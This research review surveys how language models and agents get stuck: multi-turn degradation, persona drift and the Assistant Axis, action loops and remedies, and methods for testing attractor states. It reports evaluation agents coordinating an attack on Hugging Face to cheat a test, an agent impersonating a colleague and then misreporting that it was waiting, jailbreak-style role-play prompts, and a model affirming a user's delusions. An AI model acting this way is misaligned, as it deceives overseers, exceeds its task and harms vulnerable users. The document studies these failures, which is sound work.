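In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7. The 17.6 estimate is doubtful because that equilibrium isn't stable under the researchers' own formula. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44, so any departure from the equilibrium would change direction and grow by 44% on the next turn.

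### When a task arrives in pieces

A model can also stay off track even after a person has given it all the information it needs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user reveal each of 600 tasks piece by piece, including coding, maths and summarizing tasks.

In one problem, the user starts by asking how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting would get three.

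Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that scores were 39% lower on average when the models received a task one piece at a time. Models given the same pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. The researchers found that models guessed too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

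Running every conversation ten times let the researchers separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. A model's better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, scored only about 16% lower than before, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 points.

These conversations got stuck without falling into an attractor state, because those about the same task ended very differently depending on what the model guessed early on.

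In a further test on four of the tasks, the user finished by restating everything in a list:

| Model | Full list at the start | In pieces | In pieces, then the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

By the last message, the models had all the information they would have had at the start, and the user had told them their earlier answers were wrong. They also had more attempts, since the scoring counted the best answer in the conversation. They still scored 14 to 18 points lower, which suggests that the earlier conversation itself hurt their performance. Laban and colleagues recommend collecting the requirements into one message and starting a new chat.

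Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

Users may also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, twice each. The effect on accuracy varied by model and task. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths, but only from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On the same problems, DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls.

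When a model breaks part of a program, it may not repair it later. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changes to a program. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later rounds rarely fixed it.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third, then stayed around 60. A Llama model's score kept falling, reaching 39 on the sixth. GPT-5's plateau might mean that the damage from earlier turns has a limit, but only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question. Follow-up questions may also have been harder to answer than first ones.

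### Drifting away from the assistant

A model can also gradually depart from its usual assistant role during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this drift from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B 275 roles to play, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that fitted the role, and did the same for its normal answers as an assistant. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the assistant average to get a direction in the model's activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The further along this axis a reply's activations lie,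 the more they resemble those of the model's normal assistant answers.

Pushing the activations of Llama or Gemma far in the opposite direction produced mystical, theatrical prose. The prose resembles what Claude writes in its bliss state, although the researchers didn't test Claude.

The contrast between helpful and mystical characters seems to predate post-training. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. Post-training may therefore select a character that the base model already represents. The experiment doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference training is mainly responsible for this selection.

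Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user for up to 15 turns to see which conversations cause drift. The three models they tested stayed close to their normal assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience caused the most drift, while practical questions kept it in its usual role.

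The researchers argue that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. The meaning of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. However, a message about grief probably comes from a conversation that is all about grief, so it could predict the model's position well even if the drift had happened ten turns earlier.

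One conversation gives more direct evidence that models can return to their normal range. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. After several ordinary questions about investing, it moved back into its normal range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. Lu and colleagues describe this as an Assistant attractor. The model did recover, but the user's practical questions helped.

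The researchers also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the model's activations, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the rule adds 3 units in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers set the minimum near the average for normal assistant replies and applied it in several layers of the network.

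Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using those same tests, so the result on new prompts might be worse.

Its effect was also clear in a staged conversation about delusions. The user became convinced they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen responded cautiously at first, but the user kept rejecting its caution, and it eventually called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". By then, the model and the user were repeating each other's beliefs, and the family's concern, the only outside information that might have slowed them down, had no effect.

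With capping, Qwen stayed cautious about its own consciousness and encouraged the user to take healthier steps. In another staged conversation, where a distressed user withdrew from other people, capping made Llama suggest seeking support from others instead of endorsing the withdrawal. But the researchers replayed the original user messages in both cases, so the user couldn't respond to the capped model's replies. A real person might have calmed down after a more careful reply, or pushed harder for the answer they wanted.

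## Do agents on long tasks get stuck in the same way?

Agents often get stuck, but not always for the same reason as two chatbots in conversation. In a text loop, each repetition makes the next more likely. An agent usually becomes less likely to repeat a recent action while it has a record of it, and many agent loops begin after that record is gone.

An agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model reads the task and the history so far, then outputs an action, such as a folder search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats. If the history gets too long, the harness shortens it, often by having the model write a summary. The cycle ends when the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on turns, time or cost.

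An agent differs from a model in self-play because its actions return results. If it opens a folder and finds it empty, the model receives information it didn't write, much as it would if a person changed the subject. But this only helps if the result is new. An agent that runs the same search twice and gets the same list has no more new information than a model in self-play.

### What counts as being stuck

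*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. The agent ran the search three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates each time. Repeated actions like these are the closest equivalent agents have to verbatim repetition.

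An agent can also persist in a wrong assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Stopping the repetition wouldn't have helped without also correcting the agent's belief that Alex had received the message.

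An agent that drifts from its goal may make steady progress on the wrong project without repeating anything, so a loop detector would not stop it. During some OpenAI evaluations, agents found a shared message board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat an evaluation. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that some recognised this was outside their assigned task but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

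Sometimes agents get stuck because of a flaw in the harness. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for infinite agentic loops, places where code can keep calling a model or a tool without any effective limit. In one project, the code kept calling the model until a reply contained no web search request. The researchers' scanner flagged 74 possible loops in 6,549 agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

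That is 0.7% of the projects, though the scanner may have missed some. It reads code without running it, so it can find places where nothing would stop a loop, but it can't measure how often a model enters one. These loops are easier to fix than the other failures, because developers can add a limit that covers the whole cycle. Popular agent frameworks offer such limits, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place.

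### How often do agents repeat themselves?

*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition by tracking the state of the agent's environment. Actions that bring the environment back to an earlier state form a cycle. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeat counts as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions in these repeats. Suppose an agent makes ten moves and walks into a wall five times in a row. The first collision is an ordinary mistake and the other four are loops, so the loop ratio is 40%.

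These were the results for some of the models on FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling through the ice:

| Model | Loop ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 37.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 32.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 9.5% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.4% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100% |
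| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97% |

For the four models that TIDE examined puzzle by puzzle, more looping went with lower scores on a measure that rewards solving tasks early. This doesn't show that looping lowered the scores, because a hard puzzle could lead to both, and an agent that finishes quickly has fewer moves in which to loop. Llama 3.1 8B rarely looped but still solved only 12% of the puzzles.

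TIDE concludes that larger models within a family loop less. Most of its results support this, but on FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 and Llama models both looped more than the smaller ones. Extra training could also reduce looping on one task and increase it on another. Phi-4-reasoning had a lower loop ratio than the ordinary Phi-4 on FrozenLake (1.4% against 24.3%) but a higher one in a simulated online shop (35.7% against 2.6%).

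Strong models can still loop, despite the near-zero ratios for the strongest ones. Chen and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. On the tasks long enough for the harness to summarise the history, the model looped in 62% of runs with summaries and 33% of runs without them.

The two studies measure looping differently. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats any earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. TIDE counts only immediate repeats, as a share of all actions. An agent that reads a file, does ten other things and then reads the unchanged file again has looped by Chen and colleagues' definition but not by TIDE's.

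### Forgetting what is already done

Most of the DeLoop experiments used Qwen3-8B, which looped in 29.0% of CodeGym runs when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Both limits are far smaller than a million-token context window, so these percentages may not apply to agents with larger limits.

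To find out why summaries caused loops, the researchers reconstructed 300 histories, each ending just before the agent chose its next action. Removing the record of the last completed tool call and its result increased how often the agent repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8% of the time.

Text loops respond in the opposite way. In LoopGuard, deleting the repeated passage usually ended the loop. Seeing a repeated sentence can prompt the model to repeat it again, whereas seeing a completed search with its result indicates that the search is finished.

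An agent is less likely to repeat an action if its history shows that it carried the action out, but not if the history shows only that it proposed the action. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the researchers rebuilt the history from before the agent first took the repeated action. Given that history, it chose the action 73.7% of the time. Adding a note that it had proposed the action but not carried it out left the rate at 73.9%. The rate was 4.9% immediately after the agent carried out the action and rose to 16.5% by the point of the loop, after more history had built up.

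Forgetting can't explain every loop. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Llama 3.1 8B looped in about 44% of runs, with or without summaries.

### Blocking repeated calls or training against them

Chen and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a blocker in the harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. They also trained the model itself, using DPO on pairs of actions from its own runs, without a person or AI judge to compare them. In each pair, the rejected action was part of a loop, and the preferred action was the first later one that broke the loop. For the agent counting servers, the rejected action was another search and the preferred one was marking the server as visited.

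| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, with summaries | Tasks in which it proposed a repeat | Tasks with a loop that ran | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop training | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

(The first column is higher than the second because some repeated calls return something new, as when an agent checks whether a download has finished.)

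The blocker stopped nearly all the loops from running but didn't make the agent any less likely to propose them. It also saved no computing on the model's side, since the model still wrote out every call that the blocker refused. Training did reduce the agent's tendency to propose loops, mainly by making looping actions far less likely. The average log-probability of the looping action fell from −41 to −133, while that of the better action fell from −44 to −51.

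The shorter runs can't fully explain the improvement, because the trained model looped less even at the same point in a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, for example, 4.1% of its actions were loops, compared with 22.3% before training.

Ending the loops didn't make Qwen3-8B much better at the tasks. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1% of runs, but the original took 13.0 steps and the trained one took 2.7. The same kind of training helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, a version of Qwen3-8B with more varied training looped less than the original but solved 1.5% of tasks, compared with the original's 3.5%.

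These action loops are better described as metastable states than as attractors, because agents can leave them without help. The researchers could build a training pair only when an agent had done so, and they collected 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B alone.

### Evidence that agents ignore

An agent may fail to correct a mistake even when it has the evidence to do so. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 60 of the 95 runs. In 31% of the runs, a problem was flagged, but the response never removed the error.

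The median error appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In a 50-step run, that would put the error at step 9 and the failure more than 30 steps later.

These percentages depend heavily on one annotator, because Claude labelled every run. It rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. It also knew that each run had failed, which makes a missed clue easier to spot. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence and still succeed.

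Some failures had causes outside the agents. The researchers also scanned 58 runs without using the annotator. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the final answers could easily have blamed the model.

If agents can ignore accurate observations, giving them more of these may not get them out of a loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox, a puzzle whose moving parts block one another in ways the player has to discover. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when it received accurate reports of what each move had done, and in about 66% when the researchers reversed 40% of the reports at random.

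The agent also repeated sequences of moves less often with the false reports. The reports may have pushed it to try something different, but the experiment doesn't establish that less repetition caused the improvement. There were only 30 trials at each noise level, and performance fell again with more noise.

### Does preference training cause any of this?

None of these studies compares the same agent before and after preference training. TIDE and DeLoop both tested chatbots and reasoning models that had already been through several kinds of post-training. DPO can remove action loops, but that doesn't show what caused them.

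In one DeLoop control, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on random pairs of actions from its own runs, so that the preferred action was no better than the rejected one. The model looped in 66.1% of tasks before this training and 69.5% after it, a difference that could easily be chance with 128 test tasks. The same amount of training on about 1,000 genuine loop pairs cut the rate to 9.4%. So DPO didn't noticeably change the looping rate here without a useful preference to learn. But random pairs are very unlike the human judgements that developers collect, which might reward persistence or constant activity.

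Reinforcement learning can make agents repetitive even when it doesn't use preference data. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 chatbots on simple games and based the rewards on the outcome. In a game about choosing between uncertain payoffs, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might mean. Later in training, they repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap" and suggest that training amplified whatever reasoning shortcuts happened to earn rewards.

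In one FrozenLake training run, repeated attempts at the same puzzle began earning nearly identical rewards around step 40, an early sign of the collapse in average reward around step 90. Training only on the 75% of puzzles with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse, and training only on the top 50% prevented it.

The RAGEN paper presents the trap as a problem of multi-turn reinforcement learning, but its clearest example comes from the payoff game, which lasts only one turn. Most of the models had half a billion parameters, and the larger model trained on a shopping task improved without collapsing. In the trap, separate runs come to share the same reasoning, which doesn't show that a single long run gets stuck. However, an agent with fewer ways to reason may find it harder to recover if it does get stuck.

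### Long runs that succeed

Agents can also complete very large jobs. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The job took 11 days and cost $165,000 in model use, according to figures repeated in Lockwood (2026), *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* Sumner discloses in his own account (Bun, 2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so outside checks are useful.

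In July, Willison inspected an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found the names of 563 source files from the Rust version of Bun (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026), so the rewritten program was already running on many people's computers. A stable public release took longer. Lockwood found none by 27 July, and Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists promised release dates that had slipped from 7 July to mid-August.

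This kind of work gives an agent unusually good feedback. The old program defines what the new one should do, and Bun already had a large collection of tests and software that continuously fed it unusual inputs to look for crashes. A failed test gives the agent specific information that it didn't write itself, and the result changes when the agent fixes the code. Passing tests also give the agent a sign that a piece of work is finished, which two chatbots saying goodbye don't have.

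An 11-day project almost certainly didn't fit into one context window, so the agents must have started from fresh contexts many times. That would be less risky than in CodeGym because an agent that has forgotten writing a function can still find it in the code. Nobody has repeated the rewrite without the tests or without the fresh contexts, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

### Which remedies have been shown to work?

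Loop detectors work best on exact repeats. OpenHands, a system for running coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. A broader rule could interrupt useful work. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often made near-duplicate calls, such as calling the same tool with slightly different arguments. When it had the full history, these calls were more common in the tasks it solved. Detecting a loop also doesn't ensure that the agent can leave it. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B reflect on its mistakes whenever it got stuck, it still looped in 55.3% of runs, compared with 57.3% without reflection.

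Whether resetting the context helps depends on the task. In conversations with people, a fresh chat can remove the influence of a bad early answer. *TIDE* similarly found that several models did better on FrozenLake without any memory of their earlier moves, since the current position contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. But in CodeGym, losing the record of past actions made loops much more common. Runs that kept a list of the actions already tried still looped 62.7% of the time, slightly more than runs with ordinary summaries. Letting the agent retrieve parts of its old history lowered the rate to 42.7%, which was still worse than with the full history.

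Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the agent then follows the same faulty plan or policy again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have happened in 56 of their 95 failed runs, and that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 others. An annotator made these judgements without restoring and rerunning the agents.

There is only weak evidence that mixing different models helps keep agents from getting stuck. In an experiment called Emergence World, small populations of agents developed their own expressions, such as "cold hands" for independent reviewers. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports that this happened less when the agents came from different models. But Baronchelli points out that the experimenters ran each simulated world only once, so the difference could be chance.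 Shared expressions also don't mean that agents are stuck, since they can save agents from repeating explanations. In the paraphrasing experiments, rotating between four models didn't break the two-step cycles.

Human checkpoints are harder to assess because none of these studies tested them. If errors usually begin in the first fifth of a run, as they did in the 95 failures, a person who reviews only the finished work will find them after most of the effort has been wasted. An early reviewer would need to check the agent's assumptions against the evidence in its history, because a progress report would probably repeat the mistake. In the Alex Turner run, the agent reported only that it was waiting, but a reviewer who opened the chat could have seen that the message had gone to the wrong person.

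Frequent reviews also take a lot of human time. Sumner wrote in August that most proposed changes to Bun now came from "Claude prompting Claude". According to Piirainen, more than 5,000 proposed changes were still open by then.

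## How could researchers test for attractor states and find their cause?

The Olmo experiment compared successive checkpoints but didn't disturb any conversations. Kaplanski disturbed loops, but only in finished OpenAI chatbots. To find out whether preference training causes attractor states, researchers would have to do both. They would start conversations from varied prompts, let them settle, interrupt them and see whether they return to where they had settled. They would then repeat this on versions of one model that differ only in their training.

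### What counts as the same state?

Researchers first need a rule for deciding when two conversations are in the same state. The result of Kaplanski's experiment depended heavily on that rule. With the last 4,000 characters of each transcript embedded and the runs sorted into twelve clusters, 16% of runs jumped to a new cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still in it at the end. Embedding only the latest output raised that figure to 27%. With the longer text, using four clusters lowered it to 10%, and setting the number of clusters algorithmically raised it to 39.5%.

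Each common measure can miss something:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Similarity of meaning and style | A brief change, if each embedding covers many turns |
| Topic labels | Subjects that a reader would recognise | A shared routine across different subjects |
| Hidden states | Activity inside the model | Whether a difference affects behaviour |
| Entropy | How uncertain the next token is | Which text has become predictable |
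| Compression | Exact repetition | Repetition in new words |

Some of Kaplanski's loops were dialogues, which grouped more by the kind of exchange, such as coaching or reassurance, than by subject, so topic labels would have missed much of the pattern. Relying on hidden states can instead lead researchers to overestimate how much behaviour persists. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled conversations, the hidden states differed as much as before, but behaviour persisted far less.

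Even a search for exact repetition can miss loops, depending on how it defines a match. One of the rules that Lazaridis and colleagues used to detect loops requires four consecutive lines to match, ignoring capitals, spacing and list markers. In self-play, that rule would catch the same farewell repeated over and over but miss two messages that alternate.

Researchers would be sensible to combine an embedding, a repetition measure, and readers who label the endings without knowing which model wrote them. They should settle the rules on a pilot batch and then apply them to new conversations. Otherwise they could try twenty ways of clustering and report only the one that shows the most convergence.

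### When the question creates the clusters

One attempt to map the attractor states of DeepSeek-V3, described in a forum post, shows how a measure can produce its own result. The author gave the model 1,000 long conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs and, after each one, asked it to feel which part of itself was most alive at that moment. The author then embedded the answers, and four methods of choosing the number of clusters all gave five.

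The question is about feelings and uses emotional language, so the clusters may only show how DeepSeek-V3 answers that question after different kinds of conversation. One reader suggested a very different question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the five clusters reflect real states, clustering the new answers should mostly group the same conversations together.

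The agreement between the four methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. All four used the output of UMAP, which the author used to reduce each embedding to 50 numbers. According to UMAP's documentation, it can split clusters, producing finer groups than the data contain. The author then assigned the labels with k-means, which works best on round clusters. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means a poor choice because UMAP doesn't necessarily produce round clusters.

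The author could partly predict each answer's cluster from the conversation before it, with an average kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures success beyond guessing:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

If the five clusters were equally large, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean about 60% accuracy. So the model's answers depended on what came before. Several separate attractors could produce that result, but so could a model that stays on the subject. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was "sensual".

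The experiment also collected only one new reply per conversation, so it couldn't show whether a conversation would have stayed in its cluster or returned to it after an interruption.

### Where to start and when to stop

The opening prompts should differ in subject, tone and task, because similar prompts may all lead to the same ending even when others are possible. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one reader reported that most of about 30 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, started from open-ended prompts, ended in bullet points, often about technology and AI. Another reader had GPT-4o talk to a mystical persona, and they ended up talking about breath, stillness and a "sanctuary-shaped architecture". Some prompts should also be dull, such as one commenter's suggestion to tell the models that the conversation is a test of what language models generate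 when they reply to each other in a loop.

Researchers can check whether a pattern depends on the type of prompt by leaving some types out of the training data and testing on those. Kaplanski trained a simple classifier to predict a run's final cluster from its position at step 10. For dialogues, it was right 60% of the time when its training data included other runs from the same types of prompts, but only 34% of the time on new types. For runs that continued a text, accuracy fell only from 80% to 73%.

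Evidence of convergence requires that conversations' endings be closer together than their openings were. Perez and colleagues' measure of strength tests whether the opening has stopped affecting the ending, which isn't enough to show convergence. If the endings do converge, the distances between their embeddings can show how distinct two models' endings are.

Researchers also need to continue runs well past the point where they seem to have settled. In the SmolLM-135M experiment from the same comments, entropy with a 128-token context stayed at an intermediate level for about 45,000 tokens and then fell to a lower one, so a run stopped at 40,000 tokens would have missed the drop.

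Extending Kaplanski's runs also narrowed the gap between two insertion sizes in loops that kept their full history. At step 30, 51% of runs were still in their new cluster after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, compared with 31% after 2,000 tokens, so the larger insertion seemed to have a less lasting effect. By step 80, the figures were 53% and 46%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### How many conversations are enough?

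Suppose all five conversations from a model end the same way. If the true probability of that ending is p, the chance of getting it five times in a row is p^5. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

The 95% lower bound is therefore only about 55%. If 200 out of 200 conversations ended that way, the bound would be 0.05^(1/200), or about 98.5%.

This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, which they won't be if many share a prompt. If there are m runs per prompt and the correlation between runs from the same prompt is r, then n runs are worth roughly

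n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With five prompts, 40 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 conversations are worth about 16. It would be much better to use 200 prompts once each. Kaplanski had only five families of prompts in the main experiment, which is why the estimate of roughly 40 tokens to move half the runs has a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242.

Comparing two checkpoints also takes more conversations than most self-play studies have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attractor rates of 60% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 40 independent conversations per checkpoint. If the rates are 60% and 50%, they need about 385.

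Even many short runs can't show that a state is permanent. If a conversation has a 2% chance of leaving a state on each turn, it has about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of staying for 30 turns, though the average stay is only 50 turns. If researchers watched 100 conversations for 30 turns each and saw no exits, they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of leaving is below about 0.1% per turn. At a rate of 0.1%, conversations would still leave after 1,000 turns on average.

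### Disturbing a settled conversation

Researchers can copy a conversation exactly and continue it in several ways, which they can't do with people. Kaplanski's method uses three runs from the same opening. Two continue undisturbed, and the experimenter inserts text into the third. With a 400-token insertion, 67% of disturbed runs finished in a different cluster from the undisturbed run they were compared with. Pairs of undisturbed runs finished in different clusters 35% of the time, so the insertion's effect was about 32 percentage points.

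The final cluster alone doesn't show whether a run left and came back. Of the 200 runs with a 400-token insertion, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the end of the run, 13 of those had returned to the original cluster, 32 had stayed in the new one and 24 were in a different one. (By these counts, 28% of all runs left and did not return, although the paper elsewhere gives about 36%.) So few returns are weak support for calling the original clusters attractor states. But the twelve clusters were narrow, and another clustering method found only one or two large groups in this kind of loop, so some of the runs that seemed to leave may have moved within a single state.

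The way the text enters the conversation also matters. In loops where each output replaces the one before it, Kaplanski first replaced the model's output with the foreign text, and 90–98% of runs finished in a different cluster from their twins. When the model saw the text for one step but its own reply became the next input, only 12–32% did. Most of the original effect came from the experimenter overwriting the conversation, so in self-play researchers should add a message without deleting any, and measure only what the models write afterwards.

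Researchers should also vary the size and content of the insertion. An unrelated paragraph, a practical question and a passage from another conversation could have very different effects. In Kaplanski's full-history loops, long insertions permanently moved 54–58% of runs out of their original cluster when the insertion repeated one passage, and 74–79% when it combined passages from several runs.

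Inserting 80 tokens of off-topic text changed the final cluster in 78% of Kaplanski's dialogues when the insertion came at step 15, but in only 52% when it came at step 25. The dialogues may have become more settled by then, but the later insertions also had less time to take effect, because every run stopped at step 30. Researchers could separate these explanations by continuing every run for the same number of turns after the insertion.

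After an interruption, a conversation may return to its settled pattern because the old messages are still in the context window and the model imitates them. To check this, researchers could make several copies of the interrupted conversation and delete the messages that show the pattern from some of them. If only the copies that keep those messages return to the pattern, the messages are causing the return. If the others return just as often, the cause is more likely to be the model's weights or its standing instructions.

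Dongre and colleagues came close to such a test when they reminded models of their goal. Divergence from the reference model dropped immediately for most models, but in some cases rose again later. The later rise is some evidence of a return, though the runs were too short to show where the divergence would settle.

### Measuring how long a state lasts

Some conversations will still be in a state when the experiment ends, so researchers will know only the minimum time that state lasted. Statisticians call these cases right-censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis to handle a similar problem. It records the first step at which an agent makes a "claim" that ends its run, and treats agents that reach step 20 without one as censored.

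The same method works for exits from a state. Suppose 100 conversations have entered one. Ten leave within ten turns, and another 40 then reach the experiment's time limit because they entered late. Of the 50 still running, five leave over the next ten turns. The estimated chance of staying for 20 turns is

(90/100) × (45/50) = 81%

Counting 15 exits out of 100 would give 85%, because it treats the 40 unfinished conversations as if they had lasted the full 20 turns.

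Counting exits could also reveal a tenfold fall in the exit rate, which researchers would probably miss if they only compared how conversations ended at turn 30. If preference training cut the rate from 0.5% to 0.05% per turn, and researchers followed 100 looping conversations from each checkpoint for another 100 turns, they would expect about 39 exits with the checkpoint from before training and five with the one from after.

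Researchers can also test whether a state becomes harder to leave with time, but a falling exit rate doesn't prove it. If half the conversations always had a 10% chance of leaving per turn and the other half always had a 1% chance, the average exit rate would start at 5.5% and fall to about 2.2% after 20 turns, because most of the conversations that leave easily would be gone. Researchers could test this better by cutting the same transcript after five turns in the state and after 25, continuing each version many times, and comparing the exit rates.

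*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gives some support for simple models of these changes. It treats conversations as moving between two states, agreement and disagreement. A Markov model that uses only the current state predicted the rate of agreement about as well as one that also uses the previous state. Assuming a constant rate of agreement gave nearly twice the error. But the model pools all the conversations, so it could fit the average well even if some conversations were much more likely than others to stay in the same state.

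Scientists who simulate molecules face similar problems, since a molecule can stay in one shape for most of a simulation. The *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (2026), a discussion of their methods, lists two measures that would transfer well. The implied timescale is

t = −τ / log λ

where τ is the number of turns between observations and λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. If λ is 0.945 from one turn to the next, t is about 18 turns. Observing the same chain every five turns should give a λ of about 0.75 and the same timescale. If λ is 0.85 instead, t comes out at 31, which suggests that the chosen states leave out something that persists, such as the tone of the transcript.

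The committor is the probability of reaching one state before another. To estimate it, researchers could continue the same half-finished conversation 100 times and count how often it reaches mutual thanks before it returns to an ordinary subject. A conversation with a committor near 50% is on the boundary between the two basins. Running two checkpoints from the same boundary transcripts would show which one reaches mutual thanks first more often.

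### Separating the training stages

The causal experiment needs one base model and several models trained from it. Besides the usual sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, researchers would need a branch that goes straight from SFT to RLVR. Olmo's RL-Zero models can't serve as that branch, because they skip SFT as well as DPO.

With both branches, researchers could also see whether the stages interact. Suppose 10% of conversations end in mutual thanks after SFT, 15% after SFT and DPO, 15% after SFT and RLVR, and 60% after all three. DPO and RLVR would each have little effect alone, but RLVR would greatly strengthen the tendency that DPO started. Olmo's "zen" endings may have arisen this way.

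Researchers could train two further versions of the model to separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of the text used to teach them. They would train one to imitate the preferred responses in the DPO data, without showing it the rejected ones. If its conversations changed as much as the DPO model's, the examples would be enough to explain the change. They would train the other on the same pairs, but choose at random which response in each pair to label as preferred. Ideally, people would write all the SFT examples, so that the models don't learn another chatbot's habits from them.

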